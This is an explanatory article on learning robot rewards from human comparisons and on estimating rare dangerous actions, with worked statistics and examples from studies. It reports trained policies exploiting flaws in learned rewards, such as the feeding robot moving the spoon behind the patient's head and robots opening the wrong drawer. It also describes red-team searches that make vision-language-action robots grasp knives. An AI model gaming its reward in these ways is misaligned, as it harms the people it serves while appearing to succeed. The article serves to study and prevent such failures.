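To measure predictions, Violette and colleagues had 326 participants bet two dollars before each video on either the robot's success or a coin flip, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Bets on the robot counted as positive and bets on the coin as negative, so scores ran from −5 to 5. The researchers recorded how much the score changed after one video, which showed a failure, a success or a failure followed by a success. Participants didn't know that a person was controlling the robot arm remotely.

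| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 |
| put a marker into a mug | −1.68 |
| threw away a stapler | −0.67 |
| threw away a thermos | +0.19 |

Clumsiness and delay lowered viewers' confidence most, and a smooth movement with the wrong object lowered it least. This order is worrying because it doesn't match the harm done. A robot that freezes usually harms nobody, while the owner of one that throws away the wrong things loses something each time. However, each failure had only about 30 viewers, and after correction for multiple tests, the evidence for a difference between failure types narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.068 against 0.05).

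If people judge training clips in the same way, the reward model will penalise a hesitant robot more than one that confidently does the wrong thing. That would be a problem because a robot ought to hesitate when a child comes near. But evaluators who compare clips don't bet on the robot's next attempt, so the pattern may not apply to them.

Participants' confidence also recovered after they saw the robot succeed, whatever the earlier failure. This is reasonable if engineers have fixed the fault. But participants saw only two successes after the first video, and a robot that still fails one time in three will succeed twice in a row with a probability of 4/9, or 44%.

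In Kazantzidis and colleagues' racing game, an evaluator predicted hazards by marking down clips that ended with the car heading for an obstacle. However, this was one person in a game, predicting dangers they already knew, only a moment ahead. To measure the skill directly, researchers could show people robot videos with harmless and harmful outcomes, stop each video before the outcome, and ask what will happen next. Stopping the videos at different times before the outcome would show how far ahead people can recognise a danger.

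## What happens with actions that nobody rated?

Even an evaluator with perfect foresight can judge only the clips they are shown. The reward model also scores everything else the robot could do, including behaviour unlike anything in those clips, and the training algorithm searches for the behaviour that scores highest.

Suppose the kitchen robot's evaluators always compare two clips from the same scene. In an empty kitchen, they prefer an arm that moves at 1 metre per second to one that moves at 0.5. In every clip with a person present, the arm moves at 0.2 metres per second, because careful operators recorded those clips. An engineer fits the reward

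$$R = v - c\,v\,p,$$

where $v$ is the arm's speed, $p$ is 1 if a person is present and 0 if not, and $c$ sets how much a person's presence counts against speed.

In the empty kitchen $p$ is zero, so $c$ drops out. With a person present, both clips have the same speed and therefore the same score, whatever $c$ is. No comparison contains any information about $c$, so $c = 0$ and $c = 2$ fit equally well, even after a million answers. But they recommend opposite behaviour:

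| Speed near a person | Reward if $c = 0$ | Reward if $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

With $c = 0$, the robot rushes past people at full speed. With $c = 2$, it stops whenever somebody comes in.

The evaluators' answers don't determine $c$, so the fitting procedure does. Many fitting procedures penalise large parameters to keep the model from fitting noise. A larger $c$ doesn't improve the fit, so the penalty pushes $c$ to zero, which is the dangerous value. One comparison between a fast and a slow clip with a person present would have pushed it the other way. The gap is easy to spot in this formula, but a neural network may have millions of parameters, and nobody has a list of the situations in which the evaluators' answers don't determine its scores.

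### Why training finds the mistakes

Training favors actions that the reward model overrates. Suppose a familiar action is worth 2 and is scored correctly, while all unfamiliar actions are worth 0 but their scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. A single unfamiliar action has about a 2% chance of outscoring the familiar one. With ten unfamiliar actions, the chance that at least one does is 21%. With 1,000, it is practically certain, and the highest score is about 3.2 on average. A robot that searches more thoroughly therefore performs worse on average, even with the same reward model.

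Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in simulation. They speak of reward misidentification when a reward model does well on new comparisons but a policy trained on it does badly by the true reward. Their robots had to reach a target with a two-jointed arm, feed a patient with a spoon, and scratch a patient's itch. A program that knew the true reward answered 52,326 comparisons per task. The figures in brackets are for a policy trained directly on the true reward:

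| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Learned reward | True reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 (3.4) | −42.7 (−5.6) | 10% (83%) |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 (124.0) | −27.4 (128.9) | 60% (99%) |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 (10.3) | −47.2 (248.4) | 1% (97%) |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the bad policy higher than the good one. The reinforcement learning algorithm had therefore correctly optimized the reward it was given, but that reward was wrong.

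In nearly all the clips of the feeding robot, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model could predict the preferences from the spoon's signed position along one axis instead of its distance from the mouth. Both measures can give a score of −10 to a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth and 0 to a spoon at the mouth. But a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth, which should score −10 again, scores +10 by signed position. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

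The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training data, fast joints coincided slightly more often with high rewards, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The robot spun faster than in any of the clips, which turned this small weight into a large score. When Tien and colleagues removed the measurements that had nothing to do with the true reward, such as joint speeds and angles, the robot did much better. This didn't help with feeding, because the misleading measurement there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needed.

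The problem doesn't arise in every task. For a simulated running robot, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was misidentified with 780 comparisons but roughly correct with 7,140 or more. Safety around people depends on many measurements, so it is probably more like feeding than running.

### When the answers or the sensors are imperfect

Tien and colleagues also made the simulated evaluators less reliable. One kind followed the Bradley-Terry model and got about 3% of the comparisons in their data wrong. Another skipped every pair in which both clips were bad. In both cases, the reward model predicted test comparisons at least as well as one trained on perfect answers, but the resulting robots performed far worse. The skipped pairs matter for safety because the reward model can learn that striking a person is worse than knocking over a glass only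 from a comparison between two bad clips.

Testing the reward model on rated behaviour did not reveal the damage. For the feeding task, the researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one. The reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the truth than the one learned from perfect answers on the behaviour in the comparisons (0.136 against 0.165), but further away on the behaviour that the policies later produced (0.164 against 0.130).

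In another experiment, the reward model had no measurements of the food. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward fed the patient in 99% of attempts without those measurements. So the robot could do the task without sensing the food, as long as the reward took the food into account. This suggests that a sensor can be worth installing for training even if the robots sold later won't have it.

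### Features that always occur together

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for cases in which two features coincide in the rated clips and only one of them matters. In one of the paper's small grid worlds, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. If every good clip ends with the agent stopping at the goal, calm water predicts success perfectly. An agent trained on the resulting reward can stop anywhere and still get a high score.

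Asking evaluators for their reasons can separate such features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a large box. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one blue, so the reward model may learn to favour red. If the evaluator adds "because it picks up the large box", a language model converts this reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents clips. Training then requires the difference between the clips along this direction to explain the preference. In simulated tests with swapped colours and new tasks, the method's rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of existing methods, and its policies were up to twice as successful.

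Asking evaluators for their reasons would not stop the robot from rushing past people, however. Evaluators comparing clips of an empty kitchen would say they prefer the faster arm "because it is faster". That reason is true but incomplete, because evaluators have no occasion to mention a condition that is missing from both clips. If the algorithm treats it as the whole explanation, it will favour speed everywhere, including next to a person.

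### Reward models for many robots

These experiments used small reward models trained for particular tasks. Developers now also train general-purpose reward models, which score how well a video of almost any robot arm matches a verbal instruction. These models learn partly from human judgements and partly from automatically generated ones, so results about them concern learned rewards in general rather than only those learned from human feedback.

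Reward models need examples of failure, but the large collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successes, as Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboReward*. They made artificial failures by pairing a video with a different instruction or cutting it off early. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained their model on over a million recordings, including many actual failures. They note that reward models often have to score behaviour far from their training data, for example while a robot explores during reinforcement learning.

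*RoboReward* also found some evidence that tests on recorded behaviour are useful. On three simulated tasks, reward models that were more accurate on new recordings led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This is compatible with Tien and colleagues' results. *RoboReward* included models at early stages of training, whose general inaccuracy would have hurt any policy. Tien and colleagues' misidentified rewards predicted over 90% of comparisons correctly and failed because of the ones they got wrong.

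*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that success and a particular failure can increase together. A simulated robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. Training it on Robometer's scores raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which it failed and opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6. The researchers then tested the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per type of training. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials before reinforcement learning, in 24% after training on Robometer, and in 10% after training on actual completion.

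Robometer scored attempts on the wrong drawer almost as highly as successes. Before training, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts together. A developer who checked only whether Robometer could recognise failures and whether the success rate was rising would have seen no problem. Most failed attempts hardly moved any drawer and got low scores, so Robometer separated successes from failures well overall.

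The effect on training follows from a standard formula. If an algorithm maximises reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the best result multiplies the initial probability $\pi_0$ of each course of events by a factor that depends on its reward $r$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} \propto \pi_0\, e^{\,r/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. At the start, 17% of attempts succeeded, 14% opened the wrong drawer and 69% failed in other ways. From the averages, these other failures scored about 0.18. If every attempt scored its group's average and $\beta$ were 0.5, the formula would predict 30% successes and 23% wrong drawers after training. The measured rates were 27% and 25%. Wrong-drawer attempts don't have to outscore successes to become more common. It is enough that they score above the average of the attempts they can replace.

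This gives developers a test they can run before training. They collect a few hundred attempts by the initial policy, label each outcome, and check whether any kind of failure scores above that average. The test's predictions were correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' simulated studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. But the test applies only to failures that the initial policy already produces and that somebody has thought to label.

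Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward. After each simulated attempt, their program returned every object that the instruction didn't mention to its original place, and Robometer scored images of this corrected scene. Wrong-drawer attempts then scored only 0.19 and hardly became more common. But if the robot knocks over a vase while opening the drawer, the program puts the vase back before Robometer scores the scene, so damage to the surroundings needs a separate penalty.

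### What the comparisons have to cover

When a robot is trained on an imperfect reward, its regret is the difference in true reward between the best possible policy and the one that training produces. Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) for the result that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret. For example, suppose a reward model is exactly right except that it overrates fast movement near people by 10 points, and one in 10,000 moments in the rated clips shows such movement. Its average error on those clips is only 0.001, but a policy that seeks out this movement will encounter the 10-point error far more often.

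To rule this out, the comparisons must contain enough information about the behaviour that training could choose. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out what "enough" means if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and evaluators follow the Bradley-Terry model. Take a reference behaviour, such as the most common one in the data. For each feature $j$, let $y_j$ be the average difference between the best policy and this reference, and let $s_j$ be the average squared difference between the two clips in a comparison. If differences in separate features are uncorrelated, the quality of coverage is

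$$K = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{y_j^2}{s_j}}.$$

The coverage condition requires $K$ to stay below a fixed bound. If evaluators never compare clips that differ in a feature, and the best policy differs from the reference in that feature, $K$ is infinite. If the clips differ in that feature by 1 in one comparison out of 10,000, and the best policy also differs from the reference by 1, $K$ is 100.

Zhu and colleagues compare two ways of using the answers. A greedy policy chooses the action with the highest score under the best-fitting reward. A pessimistic policy considers all the rewards that are reasonably compatible with the answers and scores each action, relative to the reference, by the lowest of them. They prove that with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, the pessimistic policy's regret is at most

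$$C\,K\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ the number of features and $C$ a constant that depends on the range of possible rewards. A policy with $K = 100$ needs 10,000 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee as one with $K = 1$.

For greedy policies they prove that no such guarantee is possible, using an example with four actions. It can be retold with a robot that moves either fast or slowly past a person and places a glass either neatly or crookedly:

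| Action | True reward |
|---|---|
| fast, neat | −0.9 |
| fast, crooked | −1 |
| slow, crooked | 0 |
| slow, neat | 0.1 |

Evaluators compare neat with crooked placement $n - 1$ times, always with the robot moving fast. They compare a fast movement with a slow one only once, with crooked placement in both. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer the fast movement with a probability of 27%. If they do, the best-fitting reward favours speed, and the greedy policy rushes past the person, at a loss of at least 1. More answers about neatness don't correct this error, so the expected regret stays above 0.1 however large $n$ gets.

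The pessimistic policy does well here. A single answer gives so little information about speed that the lowest plausible value for moving fast is very low, so the robot moves slowly and places the glass neatly. Its regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For rewards that are not simple weighted sums, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that more comparisons don't remove, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to neural networks.

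### Rating the new behaviour

In the standard training loop, evaluators rate what the current policy does, which improves coverage. But as with Chirra and colleagues' cost models, this tends to correct mistakes in only one direction. If $c$ starts at 0, the next clips show the robot rushing past people, evaluators prefer slower movement, and $c$ rises. If $c$ starts at 2, the robot stands still whenever a person is there, so evaluators never get the chance to rate slow movement as acceptable.

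Evidence on how well new ratings work is mixed. Christiano and colleagues found them necessary, and Cabi and colleagues usually needed only two or three rounds on a real robot arm. Tien and colleagues tried 50 rounds in a preliminary experiment. In each round they took ten new runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and continued training. The reward model's error on test comparisons stayed very low, but the policy remained poor. The new comparisons may have had little influence compared with the old ones, or the policy may have learned to exploit a new mistake in the reward model each time the ratings corrected one. An engineer therefore can't assume that a fixed number of rounds is enough.

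### Asking where models disagree

Engineers can also fit several reward models (an ensemble) to the same answers and show evaluators the clips on which the models' scores differ most. If $c$ starts at a random value in each model and nothing moves these values closer together, one model may end up with $c = 0$ and another with $c = 2$. Both predict the same answers to all the comparisons so far, but the first scores a fast movement near a person at 1 and the second scores it at −1. The system would then pick a fast clip with a person in it, if a world model or an old recording can provide one, and a few answers would settle how to score such movements.

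But if every model's fitting procedure penalises large parameters, $c$ ends up near zero in all of them. They then all rate rushing past people as good, so there is no disagreement to prompt a question. Although disagreement is a sign that the answers leave something open, the models may agree only because they share a bias.

Much of the evidence that this happens comes from language models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward errors but did not end it, because all the members made similar mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a 2026 study of models that solve maths problems, the score from a group of evaluating models kept rising in late training while the share of correct solutions fell. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving reported in 2022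 that choosing questions on which language reward models disagreed worked no better than choosing at random. They attributed this partly to all the models having developed from the same original network.

Robot reward models can share mistakes too. In the drawer task, RoboReward-8B gave wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.95, the same as successful attempts. Its average for all attempts was 0.79. If an engineer averaged its scores with Robometer's, wrong-drawer attempts would get 0.78 and all attempts about 0.56. By the rule from *CriticHack*, training on the combined score should still make the robot open the wrong drawer more often. Different teams developed the two models, but both used robot recordings from the Open X-Embodiment collection.

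Chen and colleagues tested two standard ways of choosing informative questions in their grid worlds, and neither was reliably better than ordinary preference learning. A method that sorts whole runs into a ranking worked better. The algorithm places each new run in the ranking after a few comparisons, then uses its position to infer how it compares with all the other runs. In a task with lava, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because the method learned the wrong goal less often. But with only five training runs per method, the statistical evidence is weak. Sorting also requires consistent answers, because if an evaluator misjudges one dangerous run, the algorithm infers many wrong comparisons from it.

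### Avoiding what is unfamiliar

A pessimistic robot needs no further answers from evaluators. In the example with the unknown $c$, suppose any value from 0 to 2 is plausible. Compared with the usual speed of 0.2 near people, a speed $v$ changes the reward by $(v - 0.2)(1 - c)$. At worst, full speed lowers the reward by 0.8 and stopping lowers it by 0.2, while staying at 0.2 leaves it unchanged. The robot therefore moves as slowly near people as the careful operators did.

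This is sensible unless the safe action is one that the clips never showed. If a child runs towards the arm, the robot should stop or pull back. But every clip with people in it shows the arm moving at 0.2 metres per second, so a pessimistic robot treats stopping as a risk and keeps the arm moving. An engineer could use standing still as the reference instead of the usual speed. The worst case for any movement near people is then worse than standing still, so the robot stops whenever somebody comes in. Stopping is usually safer, but not when the robot is holding a hot pan over somebody's arm. The evaluators' answers don't determine which reference is right, so the robot's behaviour depends on the engineer's choice.

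More comparisons of the usual kind don't solve this. Suppose we replace moving fast in the four-action example with pulling the arm back from a child, which is worth +1 instead of −1. Evaluators have still compared it only once, so $s_j$ is $1/n$ and $K$ grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$. This cancels the $\sqrt{n}$ in the denominator of the guarantee, so the bound on regret doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. Zhu and colleagues' result still guarantees that the pessimistic policy will be nearly as good as any policy that the comparisons cover well. But if none of those policies pulls the arm back, this doesn't ensure that the robot will.

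Exact pessimism is also hard to compute for neural networks, so engineers use approximations. A common one is to penalise the policy for moving away from familiar behaviour. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish behaviour in the comparisons from behaviour during reinforcement learning, and lowered the reward by a penalty based on the classifier's output. This made the policies worse, apparently because they learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes as well. The researchers trained the classifier only once, so updating it during training might help. In the drawer task, holding the policy closer to its starting point only slowed the rise in wrong-drawer attempts. The initial policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts, so a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour did not single it out.

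For a robot that works near people, engineers can add the missing safe actions to the comparisons. They could record an arm stopping or pulling back as a padded dummy approaches, and ask evaluators to compare this with clips in which the arm keeps moving. A few hundred such comparisons would improve coverage more than many thousands of ordinary ones. But someone has to think of each situation and stage it, because a policy that imitates routine housework will seldom produce one by itself.

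## How much evaluation would it take to find a rare dangerous action?

Engineers could let the robot work normally and have evaluators watch for dangerous actions, rather than stage dangerous situations. If such actions are rare, the evaluators would have to watch for a very long time without seeing one before they could conclude that the robot is safe.

### The rule of three

Suppose the kitchen robot does something dangerous in a share $p$ of its episodes, where an episode is one task from start to finish. If the episodes are independent, the probability that $n$ of them in a row are clean is

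$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

At the usual 95% confidence, testers rule out every $p$ that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies $e^{-pn} = 0.05$, which gives

$$p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a robot completes a number of test episodes without a dangerous action, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of such actions is below about three divided by that number. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean episodes, the robot may still do something dangerous in one episode out of 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean episodes. At a minute each, one person would need 500 hours to watch them, or about three months of full-time work.

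All 30,000 episodes must pass without a dangerous action. If one occurs, the limit rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so testers would need 47,000 episodes to make the same claim. Even a robot with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half of what the test allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without an incident.

Training sets are much smaller. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons of two clips each for their simulated robots, or at most 1,400 clips. A random set of 1,400 clips has about a 75% chance of containing an event that occurs once in 1,000 clips, and about a 13% chance for one that occurs once in 10,000. Even if the set contained a dangerous event, the reward model would probably be trained on only one or two comparisons that showed it.

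These figures apply only if evaluators notice every dangerous action. If they miss 30%, as people did when they searched pictures for rare tools, they would need about 43,000 episodes instead of 30,000.

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a fleet of robots that runs 100,000 episodes a day would produce ten dangerous actions a day. To show that the fleet will produce at most one a year, testers would need about 110 million episodes without one, or 208 years of video.

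### When the limit is wrong

The rule can make a robot look safer than it is if the episodes aren't independent. Suppose the 30,000 episodes come from 300 kitchens, 100 in each, and the danger depends on something about the kitchen, such as a glass door at the height of the robot's elbow. More episodes in the same kitchen add little information, so the testers have closer to 300 trials, and up to 1% of kitchens could be dangerous.

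The robot must also be tested under the same conditions in which it will be used. Tests in a tidy laboratory can underestimate the danger in a cluttered home, while tests on an obstacle course can overestimate it. If engineers retrain the policy after the test, the old episodes came from a different policy, so strictly speaking the count of test episodes starts again at zero.

Finally, evaluators have to recognise dangerous actions. Missed dangers make the limit too low and false alarms make it too high, but missed dangers are probably the bigger problem because some harm occurs after the episode ends. For example, evaluators would count an episode as safe if the robot left the glass overhanging the shelf and it fell only when someone slammed the door that evening.

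### The same argument for cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take nearly 10 billion miles at the human rate.

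Kalra and Paddock estimated that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of test miles to demonstrate their safety, which would have taken the fleets of 2016 tens or even hundreds of years. They concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale, so they called for new testing methods and adaptable regulation.

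Measuring more frequent harms takes less driving. When safety engineers discussed the report on a mailing list, one of them read from its graph that a million miles, or 10,000 miles each for 100 cars, would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that this holds only if the cars face the same range of conditions as human drivers, and just as often. Similarly, a modest test of the kitchen robot can measure how often it breaks glasses but not how often it crushes a hand.

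In a December 2025 post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher on the same mailing list objected to the argument. The researcher's point was that nobody develops a vehicle without abundant precautions, so the useful question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence that engineers already have. Suppose a kitchen robot has a force limiter. If the limiter works, the robot practically never crushes a hand, and if it doesn't, the robot crushes one once in 1,000 episodes. After 3,000 episodes without a crushed hand, engineers who were 90% sure that the limiter works will be 99.4% sure, while engineers who started at 50% will be only 95% sure.

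This is a more realistic way to reason, but the researcher acknowledged that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial one. Engineers can get that initial confidence in a force limiter by inspecting its design and testing it, but they have much less to inspect in a neural network that controls a whole arm.

### What robot researchers actually test

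Most tests of learned robot policies use far fewer than 30,000 episodes. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) criticise the common practice of reporting a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. Their own examples, all on physical Franka arms, show how little a typical test can reveal about danger.

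In one example, they compared three policies for flipping a pancake and putting it on a plate. The robot collided in 0 of 18 runs under the first policy, 2 of 17 under the second and 0 of 23 under the third. With so few runs, the exact calculation gives slightly lower limits than $3/n$. The first policy could still collide in up to 15% of runs and the third in up to 12%. A policy that collides in 2 of 17 runs on average also has about a 10% chance of getting through 18 runs without a collision. The data therefore don't establish that the first or third policy is safer than the second. The ten clean drives of Kazantzidis and colleagues' racing car are even weaker evidence, because a car that leaves the road in a quarter of its drives could produce the same result.

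An evaluation may not count collisions at all. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested whether a robot could put an energy bar on a tray, they counted a run as a success if the bar ended up there, even if the robot had hit other things. Evaluators also disagree about whether a run succeeded. Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called this a failure and one called it a success.

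Conditions can also change without anyone noticing. A policy for folding shirts succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight runs from the same starting positions. If its true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. The researchers could detect the change only because they had carefully reproduced the starting positions.

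Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend a written list of questions for every run, including whether the robot had any unexpected collisions. They also recommend rules that a computer can check against the sensor data, such as their rule that the gripper must stay above a certain height whenever it touches something. The computer can check 30,000 episodes without anyone watching, and it also calculates how close each run came to breaking the rule. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, so they can warn testers much earlier. Like programmed costs, though, such rules cover only dangers that somebody has thought of and that a sensor can measure.

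### Searching instead of waiting

Testers can look for dangerous actions instead of waiting for them to occur. In military planning, a red team plays the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan. Researchers now do the same with robot policies, mostly by using a program to search for situations in which the robot fails.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, add a single risky object to a scene in which the robot normally does well. Their search goes like this:

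1. The robot performs its ordinary task in a simulator. A program records the gripper's path and marks where the gripper travels, grasps or moves back and forth.
2. The program puts a risky object, such as a knife, in one of these places. The robot must still be able to complete the task safely.
3. The robot tries the task again. If the intended accident doesn't happen, the program moves the object about a centimetre towards the gripper's path, or towards a place where the gripper closed, and repeats the attempt.

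Within ten rounds, the search found scenes in which the robot behaved unsafely in most episodes, with average rates from 64.9% to 95.5% across six VLAs. Before any adjustment in step 3, single attempts had already triggered the accident 39% to 57% of the time, so much of the search's success came from starting with the object in roughly the right place.

The VLAs that were better at ordinary tasks tended to be more dangerous in these scenes. An improved version of the model OpenVLA completed more ordinary tasks than the original (97.1% versus 76.5%), but it also had a higher rate of unsafe behaviour (90.5% versus 64.9%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that following instructions more reliably may also make unsafe behaviour more likely. For example, a robot that always reaches for a cup when told to might do so even when a knife is lying on top of it.

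They then tried similar scenes on physical Franka arms. The policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on three ordinary tasks, such as putting a cup on a bowl. With a knife on the target object or cups in the arm's path, the robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of attempts, with ten trials per task. An evaluator who had watched only the ordinary tasks would have had no reason to expect these failures.

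A search can also change the objects. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, start with an object the robot handles well and shift a few points on its surface. They test many variants in simulation, keep those the robot handles worst, and change them further. For one grasping policy and 22 household objects, this reduced the success rate by 76% on average. Random changes to the same points reduced it by 65%, and a search over randomly chosen points reduced it by 68%, so the search algorithm contributed somewhat more than the choice of points.

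When the researchers 3D-printed two of the altered plugs, a real arm's insertion success rate fell from 90% to 22.5% on one and 55% on the other, with 40 trials per shape. After further training in simulation on the worse shape, the robot inserted it in 90% of trials. This test used the same shape as the training, so it doesn't show how the robot would handle other bad shapes. The search also measured task failure, which is not always dangerous, since a robot that can't insert a plug may simply stop.

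*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a robot would succeed in altered scenes without running it in them. An image generator edits photos from the robot's cameras, for example to change the lighting or add a person near the table. A program then calculates how much the policy's internal representation of the edited images differs from that of familiar images, and uses the difference to predict a success rate. The researchers checked the predictions for twelve changes in more than 500 trials with a physical arm. On average, the predicted success rates were off by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another.

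The largest effects were unexpected. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres lowered one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The researchers measured only whether the robot grasped the object, so this doesn't mean it was safe around that person. With an error of 10 points, the method can help evaluators decide which conditions to examine first, but it is far too imprecise to measure a danger that occurs once in 10,000 episodes. It also can't find dangers that don't show up in an image, such as a pan that is heavier than it looks.

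### From a dangerous scene to a rate

The 95.5% in *RedVLA* applies to scenes that a program arranged to cause accidents, not to everything the robot does. If a knife lies on the target object in one of 100,000 ordinary episodes and the robot grasps it nine times out of ten, this accident occurs in 9 in a million episodes. If untidy owners leave a knife there in one of 100 episodes, the rate is 9 in 1,000. The search does not show which rate is right.

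Importance sampling is a way to get a rate from a search. Testers deliberately create dangerous situations more often than they would normally occur, and then give each accident less weight to compensate:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\text{probability of situation } i \text{ in ordinary use}}{\text{probability of situation } i \text{ in the test}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of test episodes, and $f_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ ended in an accident and 0 if not. Suppose a child reaches into the cupboard in one of 1,000 ordinary episodes, and the robot then shuts the door on the child's hand one time in ten. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000. Testers run 1,000 episodes and put a dummy hand in the cupboard in half of them:

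| Situation | Share in ordinary use | Share in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| hand in the cupboard | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 |
| no hand in the cupboard | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 |

They will see about 50 accidents, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, the correct rate. Seeing as many in ordinary operation would have taken about 500,000 episodes. The reduction is even greater for rarer failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that plain sampling may take billions of runs when the failure rate is one in a billion.

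The estimate assumes that a child is present in one of every 1,000 episodes. In a home with toddlers, the figure may be one in 100. The true rate would then be ten times the estimate, and the test would not reveal the error.

Even if the other 500 episodes, those without a hand, are all free of accidents, the rule of three still allows an accident rate of up to 0.6% in such episodes, 60 times the estimated rate. A single accident among them would add about 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, 20 times as much as all 50 accidents with the dummy hand. Importance sampling is therefore very efficient at measuring the dangers that testers chose to create, but no better than ordinary testing at measuring the rest.

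Testers who left out the ordinary episodes would miss any accidents in them. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states formally that the method is valid only if the test can produce every situation in which the system fails. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) therefore mixes the search with other sampling so that no weight can exceed a fixed limit. For example, if half of all episodes come from ordinary use, no accident can have a weight greater than two.

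### How well this works on robots

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used importance sampling to test a simulated four-legged robot that normally failed in 3.58 of every 10,000 runs. A neural network learned from earlier runs which terrain was likely to make the robot fail, and the test then used that terrain more often. The robot failed at least 681 times in about 120,000 runs, compared with about 43 failures expected from ordinary sampling. However, most robots that work near people will never have 120,000 test runs outside a simulator.

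He and colleagues also tested a physical robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. They estimated that the improved policy failed in 3.7% of attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. They ran 50 trials, but some had much larger weights than others, so the trials contained about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. That is enough to recognise a large improvement over the initial policy, which failed in 11.2% of attempts, but not to detect rare harm. The researchers worked away from people because looking for failures can cause more collisions and dropped objects.

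The four-legged robot's failure rate also applies only to the terrain that the researchers included. The program could choose among 10,000 combinations of position, width and height for a bump or dip, but none was higher or deeper than 10 cm. If the robot always falls down stairs, no number of runs of this test will show it. He and colleagues point out that the set of test situations may not match those the robot meets in use.

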